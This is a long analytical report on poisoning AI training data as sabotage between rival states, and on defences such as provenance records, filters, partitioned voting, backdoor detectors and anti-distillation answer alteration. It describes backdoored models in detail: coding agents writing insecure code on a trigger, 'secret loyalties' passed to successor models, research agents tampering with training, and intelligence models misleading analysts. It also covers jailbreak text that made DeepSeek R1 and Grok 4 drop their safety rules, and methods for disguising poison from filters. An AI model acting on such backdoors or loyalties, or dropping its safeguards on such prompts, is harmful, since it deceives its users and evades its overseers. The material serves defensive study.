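Distrust could do more damage than the poisoned data itself. A developer that finds one poisoned batch has to question the rest of its data, and may filter trillions of tokens again, drop a supplier or restrict its own staff. An attacker might cause some of this disruption just by claiming to have poisoned a popular dataset.

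A more precise saboteur could try to weaken abilities that the developer doesn't measure. Banerjee notes that an attack can hurt a model's real-world performance while leaving its benchmark scores intact. For example, a model might still pass exams but give up too early on long research projects. But the attacker would have to guess which tests the developer runs, and customers would probably complain once they used the model.

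Poisoning public data to make a model generally worse therefore looks like a poor way to overtake a rival. An insider who introduces bugs into the training software could cause a similar delay with much less effort. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their study but consider them quite plausible in an intense arms race. They doubt states will invest much in sabotaging models until AI matters more to weapons, which they think could happen soon.

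### Turning a rival's model against its users

Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional example of subversion. In 2028, Chinese operatives break into an American AI company, study its data filters and flood public code repositories with poisoned data that the filters won't catch. The company's next coding agent then writes subtly insecure code whenever it recognises an American project. Nobody discovers the backdoor for nine months. By then, American companies and agencies can't tell which of their software is safe, and Chinese firms gain customers while the Americans rewrite their code.

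In this scenario, most of the harm continues after the poisoning is discovered. The company can withdraw its model in a day, but not the code that millions of engineers have already installed. The damage to its reputation could also last longer than a few months' delay in training.

Banerjee doubts that such a backdoor would go unnoticed, because it would activate so often. Suppose the developer tests the agent on 10,000 coding tasks before release. If one task in ten contains the trigger, the backdoor activates about 1,000 times. If only one task in a million contains it, there is about a 99% chance that the trigger never appears in the tests, but the backdoor also reaches very few victims.

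Attackers could choose a rare trigger and insert it into the code of companies they have already broken into. This would hide the backdoor better but gain them less, since they already have access to those companies. A backdoor that activates often could also go undiscovered. In the fictional attack, the flaws are subtle and no more common than in ordinary AI-written code, so a tester could see the backdoor's effects and mistake them for ordinary errors.

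Subversion could slow a rival's research more directly if the rival used the model to build its next one. A subverted research agent could recommend unpromising experiments or tamper with its successor's training data. Banerjee worries most about secret loyalties, partly because a model could pass them on to later models. This would work only if an attacker could instil the loyalty reliably and the developer found it hard to detect. Banerjee considers both plausible but is unsure of either.

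### Attempts through public data

The pro-Russian Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models through public text. Its roughly 150 websites have published millions of articles that seem to be written for web crawlers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

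A later preliminary study, which Banerjee summarises, found disinformation in only 5% of answers. The few references to Pravda sites were almost all in answers to narrow questions on subjects with little reliable coverage. The researchers attributed them to "data voids", gaps in the available sources that low-quality sites fill by default.

The choice of questions may account for much of the difference. NewsGuard tested claims that the network had spread, which would tend to select subjects few other sites had written about. But NewsGuard didn't release its prompts, so nobody can repeat its test exactly. Banerjee found no good evidence that Pravda articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. Chatbots do sometimes find the articles through web search, but a developer can fix that by excluding the sites, without retraining the model.

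**DeepSeek R1.** There is better evidence that public text affected this model's training. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher, had published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny's work and told the model to free itself. R1 did this without searching the internet, so they concluded that it had learned the behaviour from Pliny's public code repository.

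They infer this from R1's answers and don't show that the repository was in its training data. R1 may also have been playing along with a request to act like a freed model. A fairer test would have compared its answers with those it gave when the same prompt named an invented person. Even if they are right, the text loosened R1's safety rules without making it less capable, so the case is evidence of access to a training run but not of sabotage.

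Accounts also differ on whether the poisoning was deliberate. Banerjee and Aarne call it a successful backdoor attack by one person. Figueroa and Pliny compare it to a planted attack, but Banerjee's essay says there is no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories. The essay describes a similar accident with Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI. The model's training data included so many of Pliny's posts on X that a short prompt containing Pliny's name removed its safeguards.

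### When the poison reaches both sides

Pliny's writing apparently affected both a Chinese model and an American one, which illustrates a serious problem for any state that poisons public data. Developers in rival countries scrape much of the same web, so if the poison delays each side by a month, the gap between them stays the same.

An attacker could tell its own country's developers which pages to leave out. But more people would then know about the operation, and a leaked list would let the rival remove the poison too. It would be safer to choose a trigger that matters only to the rival, such as the name of one of its agencies, or to poison private data that only the rival uses.

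The damage can also spread because companies use models from other countries. Chinese companies collect answers from American models, so a Chinese attacker who made Claude worse would also spoil a source of Chinese training data. An American attack on Alibaba's Qwen models could hurt the many companies outside China that build on them. Sabotage from inside a single company avoids most of these problems.

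### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 for disrupting colleagues' training runs, then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance said Tian had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

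Fortune (2024) reported social media claims of up to $10 million in damage from the tampering. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) reports that ByteDance called such claims badly exaggerated and said the tampering had affected only internal research, not its main models.

A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg, which had seen the ruling. ByteDance has appealed.

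In October 2026 Tian gave a much milder account. According to 杨, he said he had used code GPT wrote for him to stop another intern's programs about five times in ten days. He said he was retaliating because the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' work, and he denied poisoning anything.

Tian's former colleagues responded with a document describing about four months of disruption to a small image-generation project and a strategically important video model called Goku, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) says the colleagues found code designed to interfere with training while imitating hardware faults and avoiding monitoring. Huxiu stresses that this is one side's account and that Tian had not yet answered it.

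If the colleagues are right, one intern without the resources of a state caused two teams months of trouble. Both projects still led to published papers, though, and none of these accounts links Tian to a rival company or government. The case is mainly about tampering with software, though the Chinese press often uses the word "poisoning", so it is better evidence for the danger of insiders than for the danger of bad training data.

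A Chinese court has punished similar behaviour more severely. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that an engineer surnamed Wang received five years and ten months in prison in Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model, and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan.

### Military and intelligence models

Small amounts of poison are a greater threat to armed forces and intelligence agencies because some of their data are scarce. If an agency has 2,000 images of a rare missile launcher, 100 mislabelled ones make up 5% of the collection, but they would be a tiny fraction of a dataset with billions of images from the web. The agency may also have to wait months for replacements, since it can't photograph the launcher whenever it likes.

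Scarcity also makes the data harder to reach. An adversary usually needs a spy, a contractor or a way into a classified network. But some of the data record the adversary's own forces, so it can influence them from outside by changing how its vehicles look or move in peacetime. This could teach a model to look for the wrong signs of an attack.

Armed forces have more to lose from poisoning as they buy more AI. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. They give the example of a drone that works normally until it sees a particular visual marker and then fails to attack.

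Such a backdoor could decide a battle, and restoring an earlier model a week later wouldn't reverse the result. But the attacker couldn't easily check that the backdoor had survived the latest software update, and using it repeatedly would give operators a chance to notice which vehicles their drones ignored.

A subverted intelligence model might be harder to catch. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that such a model could systematically underestimate an adversary's abilities. Analysts can't check a forecast of a rival's plans as quickly as engineers can check whether a program runs, so the error might go uncorrected for years. In both examples, the attacker gains by misleading the people who use the model, but the rival can still build new models largely as before.

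### What Stuxnet suggests

States have sabotaged important technology programmes before. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while showing operators normal readings. MIRI says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme run from a few months to about two years, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

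Similar sabotage should delay an AI developer less than it delayed Iran, which had to replace its broken machines, because a developer can often reload a saved model. However, a short delay matters more when the leader is only months ahead. Banerjee adds that the known cases may be misleading, because victims don't like to publicise sabotage and the most successful operations may never become public.

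### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could discourage states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none gains by trying. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

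States could respond to a rival's AI development with increasingly severe measures, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists model poisoning among the milder ones. It argues that this arrangement can be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will struggle to judge a rival's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials apparently did before DeepSeek released R1. A state could also mistake a harmless cloud-computing project for a dangerous one and attack it. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that AI progress comes in small steps, with no event as unmistakable as a missile launch.

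In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that states can watch for one especially dangerous activity, a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. They expect that process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also argue that threats can work without a precise threshold. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on it would provoke a nuclear response.

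The comparison with the grid doesn't fully answer the objection, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while automated research looks much like any other work in a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja want to solve this problem with inspections, and expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to make the threat.

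A sabotaged state might strike back. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that this possibility could deter China from attacking an American AI project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make escalation worse, because if AI projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, states could carry out their threats only with missiles.

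Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway. They think agreed warnings and gradual responses would make a panicked attack less likely. Their answer is reasonable if states would attack regardless, but weaker if the doctrine itself leads governments to see attacking a data centre as legitimate.

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that a victim may not know who attacked it, whereas a nuclear power can usually tell who launched a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because MAIM works by stopping a project in advance rather than punishing anyone afterwards. A developer that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who might carry it out.

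That reply is less convincing for poisoning. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to show a rival that others are alarmed and prepared to go further. Hidden poison can't do this, because the victim doesn't know it is there. If the attacker announces it, the victim can start looking for it. A specific threat to use a backdoor therefore loses much of its value once it is made, whereas a threat to destroy a data centre remains credible.

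MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. In the tabletop exercises its essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Researchers at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raised the related objection that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make the project more expensive, since the state would have to spend heavily to protect it.

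Other strategists would rather make sabotage less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and keep advancing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals.

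These proposals conflict with MAIM, under which states would avoid some kinds of protection so that their projects stay vulnerable. A developer can't easily keep its training data open to foreign saboteurs while protecting it from criminals and disgruntled staff, so ordinary security work will tend to weaken the threat of poisoning.

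## Keeping training data clean and finding backdoors

A developer can look for poisoning when data arrive, before training starts, or in the finished model. Poisoning is easier to fix before training, because a developer can't simply delete a bad document's influence from a trained model.

### Proving where data came from

The first defence is *provenance*, a checkable record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. The NSA (2025) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on AI data security that May. They recommend three tools that work together:

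- A *hash*, the kind of code that some image datasets publish, acts as a file's fingerprint.
- A *digital signature* shows who vouched for that fingerprint. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public one.
- An *append-only log* records each change as a new entry, so nobody can quietly rewrite the history.

The agencies say the developer should stop and audit the whole database if it fails its check at the start of a training run.

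Suppose a supplier signs 10,000 medical answers on Monday and an intruder alters one on Tuesday. The data's fingerprint no longer matches the one the supplier signed, so the developer finds out. But if the supplier's own employee wrote a false answer before Monday, every check passes. A signature proves who signed the data and that the data haven't changed since, but it doesn't prove that they were accurate when signed. If the developer later discovers a false answer, it can use the signatures to find everything else from the same supplier.

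Hashes can protect a curated list of images from the expired-domain attack, but pages that a crawler collects have no trusted original to compare with. For these, the agencies suggest looking for consensus, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but an operation like the Pravda network, which runs about 150 sites, might be able to create that consensus itself. The rule would also discard true facts that only a few pages mention. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it, but frontier developers can hardly do without it.

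Later experiments cast doubt on the agencies' suggestion of adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor however much clean text surrounded them, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments clean data made a backdoor stronger.

### Filtering out the poison

Developers already filter web text for spam and junk, and can add filters for poisoned text. One common method, *outlier detection*, converts each document into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, then flags documents that lie far from the rest or form a small, unusual cluster. Simpler filters count unusual words or use an AI model to judge each document.

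These methods catch crude poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* tested two of them on a dataset in which the poisoned examples contained the nonsense word "BadMagick". Counting words caught every poisoned example with no false alarms. An AI judge also caught them all, but wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples.

At web scale, even an accurate filter can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 100 million clean documents and 248 poisoned ones, so staff would have to read some 400,000 flagged documents, on average, to find one poisoned one. The developer could instead discard everything flagged, losing about 1% of its data. Only two or three poisoned documents would remain, far too few for the backdoor that Souly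 and colleagues planted.

An attacker can respond to a filter by writing more poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that beating a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison would take a thousand times as much of it, or about 290 million tokens. That is only 0.0003% of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Their calculation assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently, but similar documents would probably pass or fail together.

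An attacker can do better by disguising the poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* created its data by telling a model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while answering ordinary questions briefly. It then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject. The remaining answers look harmless. For example, when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, the model answered "59°".

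The word-count filters and AI judges each caught at most 6% of this poison and flagged clean data about as often, even though one judge had a full description of the attack and its target. When a random tenth of the data was removed for comparison, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of tests. The figure was 56% after the informed judge filtered the data, and 44% when another model reworded every answer instead.

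Most of the datasets used in this attack were entirely poisoned, and the effect depended on the poison's share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. A contractor who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could therefore carry out the attack, but someone who can only post a few web pages probably couldn't.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting knowledge of the filters between teams to stop insiders from learning how to get poisoned data past them. They also recommend regularly planting known bad samples. If one gets through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

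### A vote among separately trained models

One defence with a mathematical guarantee is to divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and use the models' most common answer. Each item goes into only one part, so a poisoned item can corrupt at most one model.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, set out the rule. If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, then k poisoned items cannot change the result as long as:

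- V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The 2 is there because corrupting a model can move its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Suppose 620 of 1,000 models vote for one answer and 300 for the next. With 159 poisoned items, the worst possible result is 461 to 459, and the original answer still wins. A 160th could produce a tie. The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker writes the poison, and it doesn't assume that the original data were clean. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents would take a lead of at least 501 votes.

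Generated text is harder to guarantee because each token depends on the ones before it. With 20 models and one poisoned example, the standard method could guarantee only the first six or so tokens of an answer. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also offer a weaker guarantee, that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output.

They tested this on an agent that chooses software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples to make the agent issue a different valid command. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. But on one chip, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Retraining only the last three layers of each copy made the agent about six times faster, but cut accuracy to 54% and the median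 guarantee to 163 examples.

The drawback would be far worse for frontier models. A model with 5 trillion parameters might be trained on 100 trillion tokens. Splitting that data 1,000 ways would leave each model 100 billion tokens, enough for only 5 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have a thousand small models, and their vote would be a poor substitute for one large model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds that splitting the data into fewer parts can give a stronger guarantee if each model is itself hard to poison. That result applies only to very wide networks and to attacks that change labels.

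Voting is more practical for a small, sensitive fine-tuning dataset. It may also work better than guaranteed. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, a vote among 20 models cut the attack's highest success rate from 49% to under 6%. However, voting doesn't protect against a backdoor in the base model, because every model in the vote starts from the same weights.

### What TrojAI found

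A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. From 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, paid several teams to develop ways to find them through a programme called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

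NIST staff trained large sets of clean and backdoored models, gave the teams some to practise on and kept others secret. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on the secret models without an internet connection. The rounds covered image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents, and were meant to get harder.

Most of the teams settled on one of two approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models to compare, but it became much less effective as models grew. *Trigger inversion* repeatedly adjusts an input to push the model towards a suspicious output, then checks whether the resulting input looks like a planted trigger. It takes far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach on larger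 models.

NIST scored detectors by how likely they were to rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1. Researchers then tried the same four on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

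Weaker backdoors were not always much harder to find. In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, they lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. But the perfect scores clearly reflected the test's design in part, because the models in that round had fixed trigger phrases that produced fixed replies. Detectors in general were also sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

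Some alarms also had innocent causes. Models can pick up accidental backdoors from their data, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a flaw, but finding one doesn't prove that someone planted it.

Reese and colleagues call finding backdoors in today's largest language models an unsolved problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and a trigger can also be an idea or the course of a conversation.

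### Newer detectors for language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that finds triggers without trying every possible phrase. It first feeds the model the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make it repeat fragments of its training data. In a backdoored model, these fragments tend to include poisoned data. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. A real trigger holds the model's attention whatever else is in the prompt, and makes its answers much more uniform. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase.

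The scanner depends on the model leaking text related to its backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short samples from the model had anything to do with the backdoor.

Other detectors compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) does this with a statistical test, while *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of what changed. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) examines a method that needs no access to the weights. The method feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope that the model will happen to produce its own trigger.

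The table gives their error rates. Those for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Detector | Backdoors found | False alarms | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models | Fixed replies, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All | 2 of 6 models in one test, none after a correction | GPT-2, SmolLM2 and Qwen models |
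| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | 40 of 47 updates | 7 of 320 updates | Updates that replace a web address |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | 2.16% of tries | 0.17% of tries | Six fine-tuned models |

Several of these results are weaker than they look. Finding no false alarms in 13 clean models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The statistical test raised its two false alarms on clean models trained at a different learning rate, so a detector tuned on one developer's models may misjudge another's. The language model that read the summaries was easy to mislead, flagging only one of the 47 backdoored updates when its instructions said that the new web address was intentional.

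Real backdoors are also presumably much rarer than in these tests. If one in 1,000 updates on a model-sharing site had a backdoor, 100,000 updates would include 100 backdoors. A reader with the error rates in the table would catch 85 of them and raise about 2,200 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be correct.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested trigger searches on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Automatic searches that adjusted a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger, but instead found other strings that made the model break its safety rules.

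Trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time did better, with the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, which a real defender wouldn't know to do. In one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so finding it proved nothing. Even without finding the trigger, a defender could reasonably reject a model that misbehaves so easily.

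**Watching internal activity.** A monitor can also watch for a backdoor as it activates. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity scored above 0.99 at detecting this in controlled tests, some without any examples of the trigger. TrojAI researchers got a median of 0.993, but they trained their classifiers on inputs containing the trigger. The average score was 0.998 when the planted reply came straight after the trigger in training, but fell to 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later. These monitors can stop a bad action, but may not reveal the backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

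**Behavioural tests.** Finding a backdoor is hardest for testers who see only a model's answers. Feeding answers back finds the backdoor in an average of 2.16% of tries, so testers would need about 106 tries for a 90% chance of finding it. The same number of tries would have about a 16% chance of raising a false alarm on a clean model. The 2.16% is an average across six models, and the method never found the backdoor in one of them.

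*Phantom Transfer* tested its models by asking them directly about their favourite things. An AI judge flagged every test of models with a constant bias, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the bias needed a trigger. These results support Banerjee and Aarne's view that such tests are inadequate for national security.

### Removing a backdoor or starting again

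A developer that knows the trigger can train the model to respond normally to it. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, further training may leave the backdoor in place. Microsoft cites experiments by Anthropic in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. A newer method disturbs the model's internal activity during training to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown.

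It may also be possible to remove a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Turning off certain internal features suppressed the switch. But the features that recognised the trigger did not always control the switch, so a defender could find them and still leave the backdoor working.

Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their models more bluntly. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of one backdoor from about 21% to 10%, but it also cut the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Deleting 90% of various parts raised the success rate of another backdoor, which made answers negative, from 46% to between 61 and 81%, while general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing. Reese and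 colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

Restoring a version saved before the model trained on the poisoned data is more reliable. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each saved version, along with a record of its training data and test results. The developer can then check that the model it is running matches the one it approved. This check detects a file swapped by an intruder, but not a backdoor the model learned in approved training.

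The check is also much harder during training, because the weights and their fingerprint change at every step. Saving a 2-terabyte model at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. A developer that saves less often has to repeat some clean training when it goes back to an earlier copy.

The developer also has to know how far back to go to find a clean copy of the model, and provenance records help it work that out. If the log shows that a bad batch entered training in week eight, the copy from week seven is free of it. The developer must also check any text that the poisoned model generated for training other models, which it can find only if it recorded which model generated each text.

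Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an organisation could keep using a suspect model for narrow tasks in an isolated system, with close monitoring, until a replacement is ready. It could also have another company's model check the work, though this helps only if the second model wasn't trained on the same poisoned data.

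## Altered answers and hidden marks as defences against theft

A developer can also poison the answers that a rival trains on. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI told American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied data are worth less. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that when developers are highly confident a request is malicious, the agencies want them to do this without telling the user.

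Wrong answers are a weak defence because distillers usually discard answers that fail a check. The agencies say the Chinese companies also run quality tests designed to detect countermeasures. An altered answer therefore has to look right, and preferably be right, while being poor training data for the student model.

### Choosing words that teach badly

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to do this one token at a time. The developer doesn't know what model the rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. For each token the teacher might write next, the method estimates how much worse the stand-in would become at a chosen task if it trained on that token. It then adjusts the teacher's choice:

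- new probability is proportional to exp(log p ÷ τ + λ × Δ)

Here *p* is the teacher's original probability for the token, τ sets how random its choices are, Δ is the estimated harm to the student, and λ is the weight the developer gives to that harm.

Training the stand-in on every possible token would take far too long, so Savani and colleagues keep two copies of it, one with its weights nudged to make it worse at the task. A token is harmful if the nudged copy gives it a higher probability than the ordinary copy does.

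Suppose the teacher would normally write "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40%, with τ = 1. If λ × Δ is 1 for "thus" and 0 for "so", the teacher writes "thus" 64% of the time instead. A word with a 1 in 10,000 chance would stay very rare even with the same bonus, so the text remains plausible.

In tests on maths problems, the teacher could still get 70% right while its answers left the student worse than if it had never trained on them. Making the teacher's choices more random hurt the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which raising λ makes the student worse faster than it does the teacher.

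Other methods rewrite the teacher's finished reasoning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), rewriting cut the student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, to about 10%, close to guessing. Swapping only 30 tokens had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) concentrates the changes in the few passages that matter most, to make them harder for a distiller to notice.

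A teacher can also reach the right answer through reasoning that is unpleasant or confusing to read. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure fluency and usability as well as accuracy.

### What reinforcement learning undoes

Researchers had tested these defences on student models straight after distillation, but a serious rival would normally continue training with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) included this step in its test of antidistillation sampling, which used a student with 0.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion.

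| Strength of the alteration | Relative loss in the teacher's accuracy | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Worse than with unaltered answers | About the same as with unaltered answers |
| Mild | 30% | Worse | About the same |
| High | 86% | Much worse | Still worse |

Students that learned from the low and mild versions also beat one that had only reinforcement learning, so the rival still gained by copying.

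In Javaheri and colleagues' explanation, distillation mainly widens the range of problems a student can sometimes solve, and reinforcement learning then makes the student solve them reliably. A student that solves a problem in only 5% of attempts still has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning a correct solution to reward.

They think even a 10% loss of accuracy would be too much to impose on customers. The agencies' proposal partly avoids that problem because only suspected distillers would get the altered answers, so a developer could use the high setting. But answers that bad would probably fail the distiller's quality checks.

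Summarising a model's reasoning had a similar weakness. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand summaries into approximate reasoning, then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the result. In a test with an open teacher model, the student at first did worse than one trained on the full reasoning, but reinforcement learning essentially closed the gap. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They point out that Anthropic's published tests of its defences also left out reinforcement learning, so those tests may overstate the protection.

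These students were all small and learned only mathematics. A frontier-sized student learning long programming tasks might behave differently, though Javaheri and colleagues expect summaries to leak useful information in that case too. They see more promise in defences that examine many related requests together, but say developers seem to detect campaigns that way only in hindsight.

In Fable 5, Anthropic condenses the notes that the model writes between uses of its tools, as well as summarising its main reasoning. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a smaller Claude model paraphrases any such note between 50 and 500 tokens long. Student models trained on the paraphrased notes gained clearly less at coding and hacking, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass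 them. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the defences also leave honest users less able to see what the model is doing.

### Who gets the worse answers

A developer that alters answers must know who will read them, or it may harm legitimate users. According to Anthropic, the proxy services that supply distillers often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. If Anthropic had secretly altered the Claude replies that Moonshot passed on to its own customers, people uninvolved in distillation would have received worse code or analysis.

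In June 2026, Anthropic tried secretly weakening its model's answers for a different purpose. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, a public document about the model's abilities and safeguards, it announced hidden limits on requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. The model would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by modifying the prompt. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

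Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic apologised and dropped the plan within 48 hours. It now openly passes such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguards against distillation were already visible, although WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden limits as a defence against distillation. In February, Anthropic had said it was developing countermeasures that would make answers less useful to distillers "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Three months after Anthropic's reversal, the agencies recommended hidden changes for suspected distillers.

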